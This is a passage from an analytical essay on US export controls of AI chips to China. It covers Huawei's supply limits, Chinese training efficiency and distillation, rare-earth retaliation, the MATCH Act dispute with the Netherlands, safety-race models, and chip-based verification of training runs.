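The argument is stronger for software. Developers find Huawei's programming tools much harder to use than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI expects that Chinese developers who have to use Ascend will find its faults and help Huawei fix them. Large orders of Nvidia chips make that work less urgent.

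Beijing also decides how much Chinese companies depend on American chips. Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s by early March 2026, when it reportedly paused production to wait for Chinese import approvals, according to the Institute for Progress. The think tank also expects Beijing to keep American chips out of critical infrastructure, which would guarantee Huawei some buyers whatever exports Washington allows.

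Selling chips to China would give it a large and immediate gain in compute, while any delay to Huawei is uncertain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more AI compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does as many operations a second as an H100, so 3 million of them would provide over three times as much compute as Huawei's output this year. As long as Huawei is short of memory, selling chips probably helps Chinese AI much more than it hurts Huawei. That could change around 2028 if memory becomes plentiful and Huawei has to compete for customers.

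Denying China chips also brings money to Chinese suppliers, consistent with Khan and Flynn's argument. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that CXMT's shares rose nearly 500% on their first day of trading in 2026 and that ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the company. But memory is scarce everywhere, so CXMT would have attracted investors even without the controls.

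### Close behind with much less compute

The shortage is large, but the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. In late November 2026, the commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, illustrated the American lead as growing from between three and six months to nine months, without stating a method. In August, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rated China and the rich democracies "at parity" in models and the democracies "dominant" in chips.

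A rough calculation shows how surprising this is. The compute used to train leading language models has grown four to five times a year. If a country with $R$ times less compute simply did everything later, its lag in years would be

$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

where $g$ is the yearly growth factor. Epoch's shares of 72% and 10% give $R = 7.2$, and with $g$ between 4 and 5 the lag comes out at 15 to 17 months. The formula assumes equal methods and the same division of compute among companies and uses, so it is only a yardstick. Still, Chinese developers seem to be doing better than their chips alone would predict.

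One reason is efficiency. Training compute is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) that are active at a time and $D$ is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Many Chinese developers build "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only a small part of the network for each token. LongCat 2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates about 48 billion. With 35 trillion tokens, Cunningham estimates its training at $10^{25}$ operations, about a thirty-third of what it would take with every parameter active.

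DeepSeek made this approach famous. The company trained its V3 model on H800s, the weakened H100s that Nvidia made for China, and the final run took 2.8 million chip-hours, according to its technical report. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers to save time and memory. But it published these methods, so American companies can apply them to far more chips. Efficient methods let a developer with few chips build a good model, but they close the gap with rivals only until those rivals adopt them.

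Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, also lets developers get by with less compute, because the stronger model's owner has already done much of the discovery. In September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. If the official is right, chip controls have been weaker than they look on paper, because China could get some of the benefit of American compute through the text that American models produce. Parekh writes that American labs and Washington moved in November to block distillation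 too, so the next Chinese models should give better evidence of how much it has helped.

Chinese developers have also turned to open models, which anyone can download and adapt. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) studied copying on GitHub, a code-sharing site, around four American policy events from August 2022 to December 2024. Three of the events were export controls. Weekly copies per language-model project rose by 0.143 among developers they associate with China and by 0.012 among those they associate with the United States.

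This is a correlation, and the measure is crude. Jin and colleagues guess where a developer is from the hour of the copy, assigning everything up to hour 17 to China and the rest to the United States. China's 18 hours probably include the European working day. A rise spread evenly over the clock would look three times as large for China as for the United States, although the measured difference is twelvefold. DeepSeek also released V3 less than four weeks after the last event, and programmers would have copied a popular new model anyway. Chinese policy already favoured open source before the 2022 controls. The controls may have sped up the move to open models, but the study can't separate their effect from these other influences.

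### Where a shortage would show

The size of the model gap doesn't show whether the controls worked, because nobody knows what Chinese AI would look like without them. A gap of nine months could mean that compute matters little, or that Chinese developers would be level or ahead if they could buy chips freely. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies bought about 116,000 H800s before October 2023 and nearly 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, so the shortage was milder for much of the period than the rules suggest.

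China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, so they would probably have bought far fewer chips than their American rivals even in a free market. But their revenue may be low partly because they have too few chips to serve customers.

A single training run is also a poor measure of the shortage, because a developer with weak chips can use more of them or wait longer. Meituan trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham estimates that a cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs (the version with faster memory) could train a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3, which some Western commentators call frontier-class, in about 49 days. The same number of Nvidia's GB300s could in theory train it in five days.

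However, the final run may use a fifth or less of the compute needed to develop a model. Researchers also test designs and train smaller versions before it, and train the model further afterwards. If the final run takes 49 days and is a fifth of the total, development would occupy that cluster for about 245 days. A company with ten times the compute can try many more ideas in that time, and the benefit may appear only in later models.

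DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026, eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reported a more sober mood in the industry. That month, Justin Lin of Alibaba's Qwen team told a conference in Beijing that OpenAI put a massive amount of compute into next-generation research. Lin's own team was stretched thin and used most of its chips to serve existing customers.

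DeepSeek's supply of chips is strained. In leaked remarks to investors in July 2026, Liang said DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham estimates that these could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they ran mostly the smaller V4 Flash model, but only 3.1 to 4.8 trillion with the larger V4 Pro. Demand is perhaps 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, not counting the free chat service. DeepSeek now plans a data centre with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is about half of the 950DTs Epoch expects Huawei to make this year.

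## Retaliation, disputes among allies and the value of a lead

In July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its licensing rule for immersion DUV machines, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences too. Makers of chips, radar and infrared optics use both metals, and China produces about 98% of the world's raw gallium. In December 2024, a day after Washington restricted HBM exports, Beijing banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

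China's export controls on these metals use the same chokepoint strategy against the United States. American factories need the metals, few other countries refine them, new refineries take years to build, and Beijing licenses the exporters. The controls also have the same weaknesses, since goods can be rerouted through third countries. Nvidia servers reach China through Malaysia, and Reuters reported in July 2025 that American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico had jumped after the ban. The economic stakes were small at first. The U.S. Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete halt to Chinese gallium and germanium exports would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, about 0.01 percent of its output.

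Rare earths gave China far more leverage. These metals go into the strong magnets in car motors, missiles and disk drives, and China does about 90% of the refining. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and within weeks Ford had to close a Chicago car plant for a week because it lacked magnets. A chip ban works more slowly, because the chips a country already owns keep running. Magnet restrictions are therefore well suited to bargaining, where a threat has to do damage before the talks end, while chip bans are better suited to denying a rival the technology.

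Beijing imposed the April controls in response to American tariffs, not chip controls, but Washington's concessions included changes to chip policy. In July 2025 it lifted a weeks-old restriction on chip design software as part of a deal to resume rare earth shipments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also linked the decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China with the magnet deal, although other officials said they wanted to keep Chinese developers on American technology, and Nvidia had lobbied hard for the sales.

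The clearest exchange of concessions came that autumn. Ten days after BIS extended its controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies, China announced that foreign firms would need its permission to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. The rule closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. Each government then suspended its new measure for a year. China therefore used its leverage to secure the withdrawal of two recent additions to US controls and perhaps the release of one weakened chip, but it did not gain access to EUV machines or Nvidia's best processors.

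China's leverage from rare earths will also shrink as buyers find other suppliers. Japan cut its dependence on Chinese rare earths from about 90% to about 60% after China restricted exports to Japan in 2010. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the November 2026 rule on rented chips economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry promised countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way". Both statements came days before a summit between Xi and Trump, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures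 over AI chip curbs* (2026), so they were partly an opening position.

### The MATCH Act and the allies

American allies can suffer retaliation for a policy they did not choose. China's 2025 rare-earth controls also hit European companies, and Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, expects Beijing to make an example of the Netherlands if ASML stops servicing Chinese machines. China has put pressure on the Dutch before. When the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in autumn 2025, China blocked exports from its Chinese plant, and European carmakers ran short of simple chips. The Dutch suspended the order that gave them control in November.

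A U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, could put ASML in this position. It would require officials to list the chipmaking tools that China cannot produce in volume at the market leader's quality, which is close to a legal definition of a chokepoint. The list would have to include every immersion DUV machine, regardless of performance. Suppliers could not sell these tools anywhere in China except to existing foreign-owned factories. As introduced, the bill would also end servicing at advanced Chinese factories and at any run by Huawei, SMIC, CXMT and several others. Servicing covers repairs, remote help, software updates and training.

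Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. After that, the United States would apply its own controls to their machines on the basis of the American parts and technology inside them. The law would expire after five years.

As of 4 December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had just backed adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for over half a century. One of the two other chip bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at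 least 18 months.

Supporters of the MATCH Act argue that American toolmakers already lose orders to foreign rivals because of export controls. The economist Samuel Hammond says the bill would "turn a theoretical chokepoint into a real one" (Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, 2026). The sponsors also want to stop Chinese firms from using subsidiaries and front companies to get around blacklists (Senate Democrats, *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*).

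The bill would probably hurt Chinese chipmakers more by ending servicing than by banning new sales. More than 300 ASML machines run in China, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). A five-year ban on new sales would therefore have little effect on those two companies for the first three years. But without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would start losing yield within 12 to 18 months. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says ending servicing could make Huawei's machines obsolete "within a few years".

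But negotiators weakened the bill's provision on servicing. According to Faisal, ASML would now need American permission to service restricted tools, whereas the original text told officials to refuse it. Tom's Hardware reported in *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* that the ban on immersion DUV sales and the 150-day deadline survived. The bill was meant to take decisions away from an executive branch that had allowed H200 sales to China, but it now leaves that branch some discretion over servicing.

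The Dutch foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). The Dutch government prefers to license exports case by case under its own law. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to People's Daily's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The newspaper belongs to China's Communist Party and has a motive to emphasize the dispute, but Dutch statements to other outlets match its account.

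The allies disagree about aims as well as law. Reiners argues that European capitals do not share Washington's interest in holding back Chinese AI, and even benefit from the competition that Chinese AI gives American companies. The lead has little value for them, while the cost is large. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 33% in 2025. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that China has also adopted decrees that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to obey foreign sanctions, so ASML could break one country's law by obeying the other's.

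ASML argues that the act would defeat its purpose. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the law would speed up Chinese development of competing machines (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has billions at stake, but this effect is plausible, because a factory that cannot buy from ASML has to buy what Chinese toolmakers can offer and help them improve it. Critics add that Chinese engineers could take apart idle machines and copy them.

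The copying argument is weak, because a country with 300 machines can already spare one to dismantle. The argument about customers is better, though Beijing was paying for domestic lithography long before this bill and still gets very few machines. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, draws the opposite conclusion from the same prospect, telling a Dutch newspaper that China would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. If he is right, ASML loses China either way, and continued sales only affect how well equipped its competitors are by then.

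### What a lead could buy

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued for chip controls on safety grounds. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he wrote that researchers need time to learn how AI models work internally before the models become very powerful. He argued that democracies with a clear lead could use part of it for this work and still stay ahead, and he thought well-enforced controls could give them a lead of one or two years. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) extends the argument to caution in general. Amodei considers a worldwide halt unrealistic because somebody would carry on, but he thinks denying autocracies chips and chipmaking tools would let democracies build AI more carefully.

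Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so export controls would also help its business. A bigger problem is that a lead over China does not make American companies slow down. They also race each other, and each can lose customers to an American rival no matter how far behind DeepSeek is. Amodei accepts this and wants laws and common standards to restrain companies within democracies. Export controls provide time, but another policy has to make companies use it for safety.

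Critics reply that denial makes the race more dangerous. A government that believes its rival wants to keep it permanently behind has more reason to hurry and less reason to trust the rival's proposals for joint safety rules. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a model that partly supports both sides of this dispute.

In the version with two teams that know each other's strength, each team chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Cutting safety makes a team faster. The leader starts with an advantage $\Delta$. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a safe win by the other side at $1-e$, where $e$ is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing.

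Suppose the leader chooses safety $s$. To overtake, the laggard must cut its own safety to just under $s - \Delta$, which is then roughly its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it gets $s(1-e)$. The leader can afford to be careful up to the point where these are equal:

$$s - \Delta = s(1-e) \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

Suppose the winner's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the rivals, with a maximum of 1. A bigger lead then makes the winner safer, as Amodei says, and more enmity makes it less safe, as the critics say. With made-up numbers, a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.4. If denial raises the lead to 0.3 and enmity to 0.6, safety rises to 0.5. If it raises the lead to 0.3 but enmity to 0.9, safety falls to 0.33. In this model, denial helps only when it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

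Nobody has measured the second quantity. Chinese officials describe the controls as an attempt to suppress their country's industry, but Beijing sought chip independence before 2022 and might distrust Washington nearly as much without them. The model also assumes that the leader uses its whole margin for safety, and that part of Amodei's plan still needs a law.

### Chips as a means of verification

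Chips might also help rivals limit the race by agreement. Each government would want proof that the other was not secretly training a forbidden model, and large training runs need many chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training. Developers would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would then examine a sample of chips and check that the fingerprints matched the declared runs, while supply-chain monitoring made sure nobody had a large hidden stock.

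The sample can be small. If a fraction $f$ of the registered chips took part in an undeclared run, the chance that a random sample of $n$ chips includes at least one of them is

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^n$$

For $f = 1\%$, about 460 chips are enough for a 99% chance, however many chips the country has.

That calculation assumes a log that chip owners cannot alter and a complete register of chips, and neither exists. Manufacturers did not design the millions of chips already in data centres to keep such a log. Smuggled chips would be missing from any register, and inspectors would need access to Chinese factories to register Huawei's chips. The limits would have to fall as algorithms improved. Inspectors would also have to tell forbidden training from ordinary use without seeing trade secrets.

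Some of the tools a treaty would need are being developed to enforce export controls. The Chip Security Act, the third bill headed for the defence package, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips. According to Faisal, Nvidia has announced that cloud companies outside the United States must install software that can track its processors for American audits. These measures can show where a chip is but not what it computes, and only the American side gets the data. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20; Nvidia denied that the chip had any. A treaty would need hardware that both governments trust, and that trust is harder to build when the same hardware is used to enforce a ban.

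Denying China chips also makes verification harder over time. Verification is easiest while the United States and China both buy chips from a few factories that outsiders can monitor. As China makes more of its own chips, outsiders can learn less by monitoring those factories. But Washington could offer to relax its export controls in exchange for inspections.

### When the lead comes

An example with invented numbers shows why timing matters. Suppose denial halves a rival's compute for six years but also makes it self-sufficient in year six instead of year ten.

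| When the decisive AI advances come | If the supplier keeps selling | If the supplier denies chips |
|---|---|---|
| Before year six | Rival has full compute | Rival has half the compute |
| Years six to ten | Rival has full compute, but the supplier can still cut it off | Rival has full compute and needs no supplier |
| After year ten | Rival needs no supplier | Rival needs no supplier |

Denial pays in the first row and costs something in the second, because the supplier has used up its leverage before the moment that mattered. In the third row there is little difference. If $p$ and $q$ are the chances of the first two cases, $B$ the benefit of denial in the first and $C$ its cost in the second, denial is worthwhile when

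$$pB > qC$$

If the decisive advances were equally likely to come in any of the next twenty years, $p$ would be 0.3 and $q$ would be 0.2. Denial would then be worthwhile unless the value of the lost leverage was more than 1.5 times the benefit.

The benefit of denial may be modest, because at the recent growth rate of training compute, halving a rival's compute sets it back by only five or six months. But the downside is probably also smaller than the example suggests. Huawei is not short of customers, so denial has probably not brought self-sufficiency forward by anywhere near four years. Leverage held in reserve is also useful only if a future government would use it, and Washington's record with the H20 and H200 gives reason to doubt that it would.

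Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) makes the case for the later rows. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at all mental tasks. The commentary accepts that a blockade might secure a permanent advantage if superintelligence were a few years away and needed the best chips. But it argues that if AI is becoming an ordinary commercial product, controls mostly hand American companies' largest foreign market to Chinese suppliers. It responds to Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who also think policy should depend on whether progress speeds up or levels off, and who want controls tightened "to the limits of enforceability" if superintelligence is achievable.

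After the commentary was published in February 2026, models improved very quickly over the rest of the year, so its judgement that progress had hit a wall was wrong. Its conditional argument still holds, but the evidence on its premise now favours Sullivan and Feldman more than it did then. Fast progress makes an early decisive advance more likely but does not show that one is imminent.

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist whose work with Allan Dafoe helped define strategic goods, doubts that being first matters much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, change the balance of power when they spread through a whole economy, which takes decades. Germany led in the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead because it trained enough ordinary engineers to use machine tools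 across its factories. On this view, the number of firms that can use a good AI model matters much more than a nine-month lead in building the best one.

Ding's argument weakens the case for racing, but not necessarily the case for controlling chips. Spreading AI through an economy takes skills, but also compute to serve users. Alibaba's Qwen team already spends most of its chips on existing customers, so a lasting shortage could slow adoption in China even if Chinese models stay close to the frontier. Ding's examples are also technologies that only people could improve. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, in January 2025, that AI systems will help build better ones, so a temporary lead could become durable. If that happens, electricity and machine tools are poor guides to the value of a lead of a few months.
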